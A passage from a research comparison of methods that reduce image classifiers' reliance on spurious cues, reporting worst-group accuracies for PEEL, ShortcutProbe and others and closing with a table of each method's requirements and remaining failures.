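| ShortcutProbe | Balanced validation images | 88.5% |
| PEEL, last layer only | Exact edits for both cues | 89.1% |
| PEEL, whole network | Exact edits for both cues | 94.1% |

PEEL with exact edits had 97.3% in-distribution accuracy and gaps of −0.5, −2.1 and +0.5, so it nearly eliminated reliance on both cues. MD-PEEL also reached 94.1% when it could choose from the same exact edits. These edits were possible because Alavi stored the car, the object and the background of each image as separate layers, which ordinary photographs do not have.

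With generated edits, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over the three runs. The edits that removed a suspected cue repainted the whole background and changed the second object only as part of it.

ShortcutProbe's 88.5% is impressive for a method without cue labels, but it used half of the 1,000 balanced validation images to retrain its last layer. The three methods that retrain only the last layer all scored between 86.9% and 89.1%. This may be close to the best score possible with the ERM network's features, regardless of how a method gets its information about the cues.

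Alavi's figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 figures from Li and colleagues, who used cue labels to decide when to stop training every method, including ERM. Alavi used a rebuilt dataset that differs slightly from the original, trained the methods that don't use cue labels to a fixed last epoch, and tuned none of the methods. Even for ERM, the combined gaps in the two studies differ by about eight points. Alavi also left out Last Layer Ensemble, DivDis and D-BAT, so it remains unclear whether PEEL does better than Last Layer Ensemble when both have the same list of cues.

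The final table lists what each method needs and where it still fails.

| Method | Required information | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Last Layer Ensemble | Number and types of cues, with an augmentation for each | Cues missing from the list |
| Regularization with known features | Some of the core features | Suppresses unknown core features or shifts weight to cues that resemble them |
| DivDis | Unlabelled data in which the cue matches the label about half the time, and a few labels to choose a predictor | Other mixes of cues; extra predictors do not help |
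| D-BAT | Unlabelled data that reverse the network's preferred cue, and a way to choose a predictor | A second cue, or images that are easy to tell from the training data |
| Sebra | Cues that are easier to learn than the core feature, and some cue labels for tuning | Faint cues; results vary between runs |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out images with class labels on which the cues cause mistakes | Held-out data that resemble the training data |
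| PEEL, exact edits | An edit for each cue that leaves the core feature intact | Cues without an edit; a small share of faulty edits |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | Held-out images that expose the cues, an image-editing model and a reliable validator | Edits that leave the cue in place |
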